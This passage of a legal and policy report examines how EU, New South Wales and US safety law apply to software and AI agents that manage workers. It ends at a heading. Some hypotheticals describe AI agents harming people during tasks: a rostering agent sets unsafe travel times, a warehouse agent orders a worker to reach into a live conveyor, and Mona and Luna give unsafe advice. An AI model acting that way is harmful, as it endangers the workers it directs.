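Article 10 requires platforms to oversee their automated systems and, at least every two years, to evaluate with workers' representatives how individual decisions affect workers. The people in charge need the training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If the evaluation finds that decisions have violated workers' rights, the platform must prevent further violations, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

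Article 10 allows two years between evaluations, which is a long time for software that learns from data. The allowance in the four-kilometre example fell to 15 minutes within three months, and a platform could wait another 21 months before its next evaluation. The safety duty in Article 12 has no such interval, so a platform that noticed the change and did nothing would still risk breaking the law.

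Article 10 also requires a human to decide on any suspension or termination of an account, which goes slightly further than the human review that the Italian authority ordered at Foodinho. The rule doesn't cover individual delivery deadlines, and people could hardly approve millions of them.

Article 7, a data-protection rule, could conflict with safety. It bans platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state and from inferring a worker's state of health. This stops an app from judging a rider's mood by voice, but it might also rule out software that detects exhaustion. Platforms can still limit fatigue by counting workers' hours and logging them off, which is probably more reliable.

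### Employees have more rights than the self-employed

The directive gives data rights to nearly everyone who works through a platform, but it gives safety rights only to people who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one.

| Right | Employed courier | Self-employed courier |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the use of personal data (Article 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Information about automated systems (Article 9) | Yes | Yes |
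| Human oversight, and human decisions on suspension (Article 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review of decisions (Article 11) | Yes | Yes, unless a "business user" |
| Risk evaluation and the ban on undue pressure (Article 12) | Yes | No |
| Consultation on new systems (Article 13) | Yes, through representatives | No |

"Business users" are people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in the course of their trade. A separate EU regulation from 2019 gives them other protections, including rules on complaints.

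Two couriers could therefore face the same traffic and the same deadline on the same app, but only the employed one would have a legal right to protection from undue pressure. According to the directive's preamble, safety and consultation rights are specific to workers under EU law. In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), Wray (2026) urges countries to extend the safety rights to everyone while they are working for a platform. The directive allows this because it sets only minimum protections.

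A rule on employment status should bring more couriers under Article 12. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Courts must consider how the platform uses automated systems to organise the work. If an app sets couriers' routes and deadlines and penalises refusals, that is therefore evidence that they are employees. But each country applies its own definition of employment, so couriers using the same app could be employees in one country and contractors in another.

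Some platforms also use subcontractors, so a courier may have a contract with a small delivery firm while the platform's software sets the pace. Countries must ensure that these workers have the same protection as those with a direct contract. In Germany, the Bundesrat, the upper chamber of parliament, has argued that food-delivery platforms should be required to employ their workers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports this proposal. Direct employment would have a safety advantage, because the company that employed the courier would also control the software.

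### What workers and inspectors can find out

Article 9 requires platforms to explain their automated systems in plain language. The explanation must cover the kinds of decisions the systems make, the main factors in those decisions and the importance of each factor. Couriers must receive it by their first working day and before any change that affects working conditions. Their representatives must receive a detailed version before the platform starts using a system, and authorities can request one at any time. California's SB 947 does not include a comparable duty of advance notice.

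A courier could learn from this information that late deliveries reduce access to shifts. An inspector could ask whether the software calculates deadlines from past trips and whether it allows for red lights. The directive doesn't require platforms to publish their code. Even with proof that lateness affects their shifts, couriers would still have to show that the resulting pressure was undue.

Article 17 of the Platform Work Directive could supply worker counts and hours that are missing from research on courier injuries. Platforms must report how many people work through them, by level of activity and employment status. On request, they must also report the average weekly hours of those who work regularly. The Framework Directive requires employers to list accidents that leave a worker unfit for more than three working days. Suppose a platform has 4,000 regular couriers, all employees,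 who average 25 hours a week for 50 weeks, or 5 million hours in total. If 150 listed accidents occurred in that time, and 100 full-time workers work 200,000 hours a year, the rate is 150 × 200,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 6.0 per 100 full-time workers.

Such a rate would still omit minor injuries and self-employed couriers' accidents, so it would not be directly comparable with an American recordable rate. But a regulator could use it to compare similar platforms in the same city, or to see whether accidents became more frequent after a software change.

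In a legal case, courts and authorities can use Article 21 to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence it controls. Courts can also demand confidential material, with measures to protect it. The power to order disclosure matters most for records of past deadlines, penalties and trip times, which couriers can't reconstruct from their own phones.

Penalties depend on which rule a platform breaks. Data-protection authorities enforce the data-related parts of Articles 7 to 11 and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country sets its own penalties for unsafe systems under Article 12. These penalties must be effective, dissuasive and proportionate, but the maximum fine for setting a deadline that endangers riders could still be lower than the maximum for failing to explain a deadline.

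### Only four countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Together they have roughly 15% of the EU's population, most of it in Italy. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania, and reported that France was still drafting its law. Poland also missed the deadline, according to Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026).

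Haász reports that, among the other countries, Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and about ten had finished consultations or published plans. Stawiska (2026) writes in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions fear some countries will use implementation to weaken existing labour law. The directive prohibits countries from using it to justify reducing protection.

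In countries that are late to write the directive into national law, couriers generally can't sue a private platform under it, because a directive binds the state and not private companies. Courts should still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. Couriers whom a court recognises as employees are still covered by the older Framework Directive on workplace safety.

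The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Its usual next step is a letter of formal notice. In September it sent such letters over other directives and gave governments two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). If a country still doesn't comply, the Commission can ask the Court of Justice to impose financial penalties, but that can take years.

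### The AI Act and its definition of AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers ordinary workplaces as well as platforms, but only when the software counts as AI. It classes some employment systems as "high-risk", including AI that companies use to hire people, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate performance, or allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or characteristics.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks to health and safety, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Employers must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system. These duties would make a dangerous work target easier to investigate, but the act doesn't set a safe pace of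 work.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. A ban on AI that infers workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion under the act, so a camera that detects a drowsy driver can be lawful under this ban, although the Platform Work Directive may give the driver stronger protection against it.

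Many management tools may fall outside the act. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which excludes programs that only carry out rules people have written. In guidelines from February 2025, which don't bind the courts, the Commission also excluded basic data processing, simple predictions based on averages and some conventional optimisation. The table applies the definition and guidelines to earlier examples.

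| Software | Likely to count as AI under the act? |
|---|---|
| Scanner that allows 15 seconds for every item | No |
| Weekly ranking of pickers by items per hour | No |
| Delivery deadline based on the average of past trips | Probably not |
| Conventional program that assigns items to pickers in the least time | Uncertain |
| Target from a model trained on past scans | Yes |
| Agent such as Luna or Mona | Yes |

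Stan made a similar point in the article *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*. The argument is persuasive for warehouses, where simple counts and rankings can put workers under great pressure without AI. This gap will probably matter less as employers replace simple software with AI. The Framework Directive avoids the problem because it doesn't mention AI, and the Platform Work Directive covers any electronic system that makes or supports significant decisions about workers.

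The high-risk rules might not cover everything an AI supervisor does. An agent that watches staff through cameras and records late arrivals is monitoring and evaluating them, so it should qualify as high-risk. But the list of high-risk uses doesn't include instructions on how to do a task. If an agent only told baristas how to cook and clean, its developer could argue that the rules don't apply. The rules would then not cover the kind of suggestion that could have injured someone in Stockholm, so employers shouldn't use the high-risk list as a substitute for a risk assessment.

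### Proposals for every workplace

Under the Platform Work Directive, a warehouse picker has fewer specific rights than an employed courier, even if software controls both jobs equally closely. In December 2025 the European Parliament, which can't propose most EU laws itself, voted by a large majority to ask the Commission for a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces. The Commission has been consulting employers and unions about a Quality Jobs Act that could include such rules, and planned to propose it by the end of 2026. Governments and Parliament would then have to agree on the text, and countries usually get about two years to put a directive into national law, so new duties would be unlikely to apply before 2029.

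Unions want binding rules. In the ETUC guide, Wray argues for extending the platform directive's rights on algorithmic management to all workers, and for giving workers access to a data expert when they use any of those rights. Cefaliello and colleagues also call for a separate directive that would require risk assessments throughout a system's use and a way for workers to report new hazards. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, opposes new legislation. It argues that data-protection law, safety law and the AI Act already cover the subject, and that further rules would add costs and duplicate existing duties.

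Employers have a good case that existing law is enough on the basic safety duty, since the Framework Directive already covers a harmful pace in any workplace. Their case is weaker on information. A picker's representative can see the employer's risk assessment, but that directive doesn't expressly require the employer to reveal which factors a program uses to set the picker's target. Extending Articles 9 and 12 of the Platform Work Directive to all workplaces would fill that gap and explicitly ban undue pressure on workers. Employers whose risk assessments already cover their software properly would have little extra work to do.

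### Britain and the International Labour Organization

Britain no longer has to follow EU directives, but its Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees, and other people whom their business may endanger, so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty to other people can cover self-employed couriers, whom Article 12 of the Platform Work Directive doesn't cover. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. Britain had the "reasonably practicable" limit as an EU member too, and the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's challenge to it in 2007. British regulations from 1999 also retain the Framework Directive's principle on predetermined work-rates. HSE applies this law to AI, but it has not set a maximum pace for work directed by software.

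The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, put a convention on platform work on the agenda of its June 2026 conference for final negotiation. Governments, employers and unions had agreed a year earlier to aim for a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation. The draft's definition of platform workers included both employees and self-employed people, so it could protect the safety of couriers whom Article 12 leaves out. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification. Any convention from that conference therefore couldn't create binding duties before mid-2027, and governments would still have to enforce it through their own laws.

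## What does the New South Wales law on digital work systems require?

New South Wales (NSW) already had a broad safety duty, like Britain's, and in February 2026 its parliament amended the duty to name algorithms and AI. No other Australian state has done this, according to *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, an article by the commercial law firm Mallesons. Under the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026, businesses must keep digital systems from putting workers at risk and consider four particular risks when such a system allocates work. Union officials get a right to assistance when they inspect these systems. None of these provisions appears to have taken effect by early December 2026.

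### Who and what the law covers

The 2026 act amends the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* (NSW Legislation, 2011), which places the main duty on any "person conducting a business or undertaking", including companies, sole traders and government agencies. The duty protects "workers", including contractors, labour-hire staff, volunteers and people whose work the business influences or directs without having engaged them. A self-employed courier who gets routes and deadlines from an app should therefore have the same protection as an employee. Article 12 of the EU's Platform Work Directive doesn't provide this equal protection.

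NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". An earlier proposal also listed software, according to Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated*. Mallesons explains that the word was removed to address fears that the law would cover email. The removal probably narrows the definition less than it seems to, because nearly all software runs on algorithms.

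The law's broad definition of a digital work system is an advantage for safety. It covers a scanner that allows 15 seconds for every item and a weekly ranking of warehouse pickers, both of which probably fall outside the EU's AI Act. It also covers a spreadsheet formula that allocates shifts.

### Use and allocation

The primary duty in section 19 of the 2011 act already required safe systems of work. The new paragraph 19(3)(c1) adds that a business must ensure workers' health and safety "is not put at risk from the use of digital work systems". "Use" is broad enough to cover both an agent like Mona suggesting how to cook eggs and cameras that watch staff without assigning them work.

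Section 21A separately requires a business to ensure that the allocation of work by a digital work system doesn't put a worker's health and safety at risk. Holding Redlich's *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026) reads "allocation" as including how long someone has to finish a task, as well as who gets it and when. On that reading, section 21A covers pick rates and delivery deadlines. It probably doesn't cover advice on technique, so a case about the eggs would have to rely on section 19.

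### The four risks a business must consider

Section 21A also requires a business to consider whether the way a digital work system allocates work creates "excessive or unreasonable workloads". The act does not define "excessive" or "unreasonable". Mallesons suggests that employers start with existing codes of practice on psychosocial hazards and fatigue. For repeated lifting, the NIOSH lifting equation would be a sensible addition.

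The business must also consider whether its metrics for assessing and tracking performance are excessive or unreasonable. A metric could be unreasonable because it counts toilet breaks as idle time, or because some people can meet it only by working unsafely. A ranking could also be unreasonable because it always puts someone last.

The list also includes excessive or unreasonable monitoring, but the section is awkwardly worded because it refers to monitoring that results from the allocation of work. Location tracking fits this wording well when a dispatch app needs a courier's location to assign the nearest order. Cameras that only record who arrives late don't fit it, and the duty in section 19 is a better basis for challenging them.

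The remaining risk is unlawful discrimination. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025) originally referred to "discriminatory" practices, and the lower house added "unlawful". This change was useful because there can be good reasons to treat workers differently, as when software gives a pregnant picker lighter items. Software that sends every heavy item to young men might break discrimination law and would also concentrate the strain on them.

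Section 21A only requires a business to consider these risks, and doesn't expressly require a written record. But Holding Redlich warns that a business may breach the section if it can't show that it assessed the four risks and introduced suitable controls, even if nobody has been hurt. Failing to comply with a safety duty is an offence in itself. In the August 2025 version of the 2011 act, the maximum fine for a company was 6,070 penalty units (the units New South Wales uses to set fines), or 18,128 if the failure exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury.

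A prosecutor wouldn't need an ergonomist to show that a business never considered the workload. But if the business had considered it and decided that 300 items an hour was safe, the prosecutor would face much the same difficulty as Washington State did against Amazon.

### How "reasonably practicable" limits the duties

Both the duty on use and the duty on allocation apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". A business must eliminate a risk if it reasonably can, and otherwise minimise it. Section 18 lists what to weigh: how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, what the business knows or ought to know, and which remedies are available and suitable. The business considers cost, including whether it is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk, only after weighing these factors.

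A warehouse could argue against slowing its pickers because lost output is a cost. But the cost has to be "grossly" disproportionate to the risk, so a moderate loss wouldn't excuse a pace likely to injure people's backs. A business whose software records missed breaks would also find it harder to plead ignorance, because it ought to know about them. In New South Wales, the prosecutor has to prove that the business failed to do something reasonably practicable, whereas in Britain the employer has to prove that it did enough.

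The duty to consider the four risks doesn't contain the phrase "reasonably practicable". Read literally, the law requires a business to look for these risks whatever the cost, though cost can excuse it from fixing them.

### One roster built by an AI agent

Suppose a home-care provider in Newcastle tells an AI agent to cover every visit in the fewest paid hours. The agent schedules one worker for eight 45-minute visits on Tuesday, with ten minutes to drive between clients. Location data from the provider's phones show that the drives take 18 minutes on average.

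| | Agent's roster | Realistic day |
|---|---|---|
| Eight visits | 360 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Seven drives | 70 minutes | 126 minutes |
| Meal break | None | 30 minutes |
| Total | 7 hours 10 minutes | 8 hours 36 minutes |

The worker can make up the missing 86 minutes only by speeding, skipping the break or hurrying clients. The agent has also scheduled three clients in a row who need to be moved from bed to chair, because they live close together. The worker finished at 10 p.m. the night before and starts this shift at 6 a.m. The workload is excessive, and the provider's own data prove part of this.

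The agent gives extra shifts to people who start most visits within five minutes of the scheduled time. A worker who drives lawfully and doesn't rush will be eight minutes late for the second visit and later for each one after that, so only one visit in eight will count as punctual. This punctuality metric is unreasonable while the travel times are wrong.

Location tracking is easier to defend, since care workers are often alone in strangers' homes and the provider needs to know if one doesn't come out. The provider has no such reason to track them after the shift. It should also check who gets fewer hours. If the agent favours people who accept evening shifts, and most of those who decline are mothers, the result could be unlawful sex discrimination.

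Spreading out the three heavy visits and requiring ten hours between shifts would require little more than some extra driving. Realistic travel times would add 56 minutes per worker per day, or about 37 hours a day for 40 workers on similar rosters, which equals five shifts. Staff presumably already work some of that time without pay. The provider may say its funding won't cover the rest, but rushed driving can kill, so a court would be unlikely to find the cost grossly disproportionate.

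At 5:40 a.m. on Tuesday, a colleague calls in sick and the agent adds a ninth visit. To cover last-minute changes like this, the provider's assessment should set limits for the agent, such as a maximum number of visits and a minimum travel time. It would also be worth having the agent check each new roster against the four risks, but this wouldn't replace the provider's own assessment. Holding Redlich says that even when a supplier helps with the work, there must be evidence that the organisation itself considered the issues.

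### What union officials can inspect

In New South Wales, a trained union official with an entry permit may enter a workplace if they reasonably suspect a safety breach affecting someone the union is entitled to represent, who must be eligible for membership but needn't be a member. These officials can already inspect any relevant work system, including a digital one, according to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*. The 2026 act adds a right to "reasonable assistance" in accessing and inspecting the digital system. Officials need this help because, although they can see a missing machine guard, they can learn little about rostering software without a login and someone to explain the settings.

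The act doesn't define "reasonable assistance". Holding Redlich expects the guidelines to cover data logs, explanations of the system's logic and demonstrations of how it allocates work. At the home-care provider, an official would want to know where the ten-minute travel time came from and whether anyone had compared it with the phone data.

The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice before inspecting a digital work system, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. When officials investigate other suspected breaches, they generally need to give notice only after they enter. A business could change its settings within 48 hours, so the official should ask for the history of changes as well as the current settings.

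A business doesn't have to help if doing so would break a federal or state law. This exception could protect clients' health records. The federal Privacy Act governs what officials may do with personal information, and the 2011 act has a section on unauthorised use or disclosure. There is no separate exception for commercial secrecy, but a business can argue that it had a "reasonable excuse" for refusing. In a disagreement, either side can ask for a SafeWork NSW inspector to attend, and the state's Industrial Relations Commission can settle the dispute. Mallesons puts the maximum fine for a company that refuses without a reasonable excuse at A$66,770.

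The new power may be hardest to use on behalf of app couriers. The 2011 act allows entry to a workplace where the affected people work, but a courier may never go to the platform's office. Home-care workers who collect gloves and equipment from their provider's office have a stronger argument that they work there. The guidelines can't extend the power beyond what the act allows.

### The dispute over the law

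Sophie Cotsis, the minister responsible for work health and safety, argued that if a business delegates tasks to an algorithm that causes harm, "managers are responsible for the human impact". The state's treasurer said the bill would "put beyond doubt" that the safety framework covers algorithms and online platforms. Mallesons, which quotes both, reports that many commentators think the old duty already covered them.

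The commentators are largely right about scope, because the 2011 act already required safe systems of work, protected anyone whose work a business directs, and barred businesses from transferring their duties to others. SafeWork NSW describes the change to the primary duty as a clarification. The substantive additions are the list of risks and the right to assistance, and they make the existing duty easier to enforce.

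The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, a professional body, made a better objection. Its chair, Celia Antonovsky, said workers face the same risk of exhaustion or mental harm whether software or a supervisor gives them the job, and that the bill doesn't account for this, according to Mondaq. If a supervisor had scheduled the same ten-minute drives, the care worker would have faced the same danger, but section 21A wouldn't have applied. There is some reason to single out software, since a supervisor might know the roads and an agent can repeat one bad assumption across 40 rosters overnight. Still, parliament could have required businesses to consider the four risks for every roster.

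Employers' groups objected mainly to vague terms and union access. In *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, Greenwood (2026) wrote for the employers' association Business NSW that the guidelines need to define terms such as "excessive". But the act requires guidelines only on the inspection power, so employers may have to rely on codes of practice and eventually the courts for definitions.

Greenwood illustrated her concern about access with builders who run their whole business through one portal. An official looking into workloads might also learn that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning, or what margin the builder adds to wages. This is a reasonable worry, especially as a union could use the date of the pour in a pay dispute. The guidelines could reduce the problem by letting the business operate the screen and show only the relevant parts.

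Business NSW's *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* went further and called for only SafeWork NSW inspectors to have access. That would protect secrets better, but unions often hear about a bad roster before inspectors do and have more time to pursue it. Even a responsible business can have secrets worth protecting, so Mark Morey, the secretary of Unions NSW, oversimplified when he said that businesses using these tools responsibly have "nothing to fear", as reported in OHS Rep's *NSW PASSES DIGITAL WORK SYSTEMS ACT 2026*.

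### What is in force

The bill passed by 20 votes to 17, according to HRD's *NSW passes controversial Digital Work Systems Bill amid warnings from safety experts*. The opposition NSW Liberals and Nationals won amendments requiring 48 hours' notice and delaying the start until the guidelines are ready. The act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for developing the guidelines took effect then.

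| Provision | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Original safety duty in section 19 | Yes |
| Added duty on the use of digital work systems, section 19(3)(c1) | No |
| Duty on allocation and the four risks, section 21A | No |
| Union officials' right to assistance, section 118 | No |
| SafeWork NSW's duty to issue guidelines, section 118A | Yes |

SafeWork NSW planned two rounds of targeted consultation, then four to six weeks of public consultation on draft guidelines. The government must wait at least a month after SafeWork NSW publishes the final guidelines before it starts the remaining provisions. SafeWork NSW doesn't appear to have published them, and the government doesn't appear to have set a start date. If the public consultation opened in early December, the new duties couldn't begin before February 2027. A state election is due in March 2027, and the opposition has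 promised to repeal the changes if it wins.

Until then, the home-care provider still has to comply with the original section 19. A regulator could already argue that the agent's roster is an unsafe system of work, even without the list in section 21A.

National model laws could also lead NSW to change the act. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, drafts model safety laws for the states to adopt, and the NSW minister must review the new provisions if those laws come to cover substantially the same ground. In October 2026 a review of the model laws recommended a national strategy on AI that would address work allocation, work intensity and surveillance, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement by the ACTU, Australia's main union federation. Turning a strategy into a model law would take further work, so other Australian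 states will probably have to rely on their general safety duties for some time.

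## Who is responsible when the supervisor is software?

Software can't owe a legal duty, so responsibility for its orders falls on a company or a person. Suppose an AI agent supervises a shift at an American parcel warehouse. A conveyor jams, and the agent messages a worker to pull out the stuck box so that loading can restart, but doesn't mention cutting the power. When the worker reaches under the guard and frees the box, the belt starts moving and a roller severs one of the worker's fingers.

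OSHA's lockout/tagout standard specifically covers this hazard. It requires workers to disconnect a machine from its power source and lock the switch before servicing it, which includes unjamming it. Minor, routine adjustments during production are exempt only if something else protects the worker effectively, and here nothing did. OSHA therefore wouldn't have to prove that the task was hazardous, whereas Washington State had to prove that Amazon's pace was. The dispute would be over which company was responsible and whether it knew, or could have known, of the violation. No American court appears to have ruled on either question in a case where an AI agent gave the order.

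### Which company owes the duty

The company that runs the warehouse clearly owes a safety duty to the workers it employs, as Andon Labs employs the people Luna supervises. But many warehouses also have workers from staffing agencies, cleaning firms and delivery contractors. OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999) allows inspectors to cite several companies for one violation, depending on their roles.

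| Role | What it means | Possible example in the conveyor case |
|---|---|---|
| Creating employer | Caused the hazardous condition | Company whose agent gave the order |
| Exposing employer | Its own employees face the hazard | Staffing agency that employs the worker |
| Correcting employer | Has the job of fixing the hazard | Contractor that maintains the conveyor |
| Controlling employer | Has general authority over the site and can have violations corrected | Company that runs the warehouse |

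A staffing agency that can't change the agent still has to warn its workers, take other reasonable precautions and ask the warehouse to change it. The agency could tell its workers to ignore any message about machinery until a person confirms it.

The General Duty Clause protects only an employer's own employees, so OSHA can use it only against an employer whose own employees are exposed to the hazard. If a warehouse's AI agent orders a contractor's worker to reach into a live conveyor, OSHA can cite the warehouse under the lockout standard. But no specific standard covers an exhausting work pace, so if the agent sets one for that worker, OSHA can probably cite only the contractor, which may have no control over the pace.

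The closest real case, which involved no software, began in 1993 when a cleaner died while removing debris from a running machine at a meat plant in Nebraska. The cleaner worked for a contractor, DCS, but IBP owned the plant, and its staff had often seen DCS workers reach into moving conveyors. IBP's staff warned the workers and reported them to DCS, but some workers replied that IBP couldn't tell them what to do. The Review Commission held IBP liable because IBP could have cancelled the contract. In 1998 a federal appeals court overturned that decision. Judge Silberman wrote that the power to end a contract did not amount to control over the contractor's individual workers. The court also doubted the whole multi-employer doctrine but did not decide whether it was valid.

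If IBP had used an AI supervisor to assign the cleaners' tasks, and they had followed its instructions, IBP would have had the daily control the court found missing. IBP would arguably have created the hazard too, because OSHA had defined the hazard as the workers' failure to lock out the machines. IBP's contract gave DCS "sole supervision and control" of the cleaners, and the court gave that clause weight partly because everyone followed it. The clause would be much less convincing if a log recorded IBP's agent giving the cleaners orders. In an example in its policy, OSHA treats a construction manager as a controlling employer even though the manager's contract, which lets it set the schedule, denies it authority over safety.

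A parent company might also run the agent for a subsidiary that owns the warehouse. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld OSHA's citation of a management company over violence at a psychiatric hospital owned by an affiliate. BakerHostetler's *Shared Sites, Shared Risk* (2026) explains that the court asked whether the two companies shared a worksite, ran operations and safety together, and had common management or ownership. They shared a worksite because the management company's executives worked in the hospital. If the company had managed the hospital through a remote agent, it might have had nobody there, and OSHA could have lost on that point even though the company had just as much influence over safety.

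### The brand on the van

Suppose a driver for a small delivery firm is injured while loading a van at a retailer's station, where the retailer's AI agent gives the orders. Amazon delivers many of its parcels through such firms. The best-known attempt to hold Amazon responsible as an employer of these firms' drivers concerned union rights, not safety.

In September 2024 a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) alleged that Amazon and its contractor Battle Tested Strategies, in Palmdale, California, jointly employed the contractor's drivers. At the trial a year later, the government argued that Amazon had "overwhelming control" over the drivers, according to OnLabor's *April 14, 2026* (2026). But the government then proposed a settlement, which a judge accepted on 18 May 2026 over the Teamsters union's objections (Campbell, 2026, *Contested Amazon Joint Employer Deal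 Gets Judge's OK*). Amazon agreed to give about 84 people two weeks' pay without admitting that it was their employer. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it's a joint employer* puts the cost at around $250,000 if everyone claims. The Teamsters have asked for permission to appeal, and the NLRB's docket, *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its agent Amazon Logistics, Inc* (2023), lists the case as open.

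The NLRB's *Order Consolidating Cases, Consolidated Complaint, and Notice of Hearing* alleges that after the drivers unionised, Amazon inspected their vans more often, grounded more of them and cut the contractor's routes. Amazon told FreightWaves that it ended the contract because of repeated safety violations, including faulty brakes. The two sides disagree about Amazon's motive, but on both accounts Amazon was judging whether another company's vans were fit for the road. That is fairly good evidence of control over vehicle safety. Courts should be careful with it, though, because a company that checks its contractors' brakes shouldn't end up worse off than one that doesn't check. Silberman similarly warned in the IBP case that companies held liable for their contractors would remove safety terms from their contracts.

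New York City is considering a bill that would settle the matter by requiring delivery companies to employ their drivers directly. A majority of the City Council sponsored it in August, according to Sellers (2026), in *Why the Amazon-New York delivery fight is really an HR story*. Supporters were still campaigning for it in late November. The bill would leave the drivers' pace and surveillance in Amazon's hands, as World Socialist Web Site's *DSA and union leaders push bill to recognize Amazon delivery drivers* (2026) objects, but it would also make Amazon the exposing employer, so OSHA could cite it under the General Duty Clause for an unsafe pace. Federal policy is moving the other way. Sellers reports that the Department of Labor has proposed wage-law rules that would make it easier to classify workers as contractors and would narrow the definition of joint employment.

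### Workers classed as independent contractors

If the worker found the shift through an app and signed up as an independent contractor, the warehouse or the app company may argue that it has no employee to protect. The contract alone doesn't settle whether the worker is an employee. To decide that, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) has consistently applied a test from Darden, a 1992 Supreme Court case. The main factor is the hiring company's right to control how the work gets done.

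In *Prime Intl Shipping v. OSHC* (October 2025), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied this test to three men who loaded cars into shipping containers. Prime called them contractors, but the court upheld the finding that they were employees. They worked only for Prime, five or six days a week, using tools it supplied and following loading directions that left them little discretion. Business Insurance's *OSHA general duty clause citation upheld in tow truck driver's death* reports another case, in which a judge found that tow-truck drivers were employees although the company withheld no tax from their pay. The company provided every job and set each driver's pay.

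A delivery app that assigns every order and sets every fee resembles the towing company. Couriers can usually decline orders and work for competitors, which counts against employee status, and American law has no equivalent of the EU's presumption of employment for people a platform directs and controls. An AI supervisor strengthens the worker's case for employee status because it can give instructions about technique. An app that only sends an address and a deadline leaves the courier largely free to decide how to do the work. The agent in the conveyor case controlled the work very directly by telling the worker which box to remove and how.

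### What the employer knew

OSHA must also prove that the employer knew of the violation or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Since a company can know something only through its people, the law ordinarily treats a supervisor's knowledge as the company's. If a human foreman had told the worker to reach into a live conveyor, OSHA would have little trouble proving knowledge.

Courts have made an exception for supervisors who break the rules themselves. In 2013 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia ruled on a case involving ComTran, a company whose supervisor had dug in an unsafe trench. Baker Donelson's *Eleventh Circuit Declines to Impute Supervisors Knowledge of Misconduct to the Employer* explains the court's ruling that OSHA could not attribute the supervisor's knowledge of his own "rogue conduct" to the company without also showing that the company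 could have foreseen it. Fisher Phillips' *OSHA has to prove their case* adds that an inadequate safety programme can make misconduct foreseeable, but OSHA had offered no evidence of one.

Three years later, in *John Quinlan v. Secretary, USDOL, et al*, the same court, the Eleventh Circuit, declined to extend the exception to a foreman who had worked without fall protection alongside a subordinate. This case is closer to the conveyor example because the employer was responsible for what the foreman knew about the subordinate's violation, and an agent that orders a violation doesn't operate the machine itself.

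An AI agent isn't a person, however, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A regulator could still argue that an employer who gives software a supervisor's job should answer for the information the software holds, because otherwise replacing a foreman with an AI agent would make violations harder to prove. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible. But that case was about misleading a customer and didn't require proof that the airline knew the advice was wrong.

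The employer's best defence is that the agent had information that a box was stuck, but perhaps none about whether the belt was live. This defence would be weak if the agent received data from the conveyor's controls or video showing the worker's arm.

Courts will more likely treat the agent as equipment, because that requires no new theory of knowledge for software. They would then ask whether people at the company could have discovered the danger. Suppose the agent sends 400 messages a day, and in the 60 days before the injury, three of its 24,000 messages told someone to reach into a machine with the power on. A manager who read a random 5% of the messages would have had only a 14% chance of seeing any of them. A search for words such as "jam" and "stuck" would probably have found all three in an afternoon. An employer with a searchable log would struggle to argue that reasonable diligence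 couldn't have uncovered the problem. If a manager did read one of those messages and left the agent unchanged, OSHA could allege a willful violation. The maximum penalty for a willful violation in 2025 was $165,514, ten times the maximum for a serious one.

If the log contained no earlier warnings, OSHA would have to use more general evidence to show that the failure was foreseeable. Mona suggested a dangerous way to cook eggs, and Luna failed to apply its own handbook, so an employer could foresee that agents improvise and don't always apply their rules. But an employer that staged a few hundred jams before launch and got a safe answer every time could reasonably argue that this failure was unforeseeable.

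### The misconduct defence

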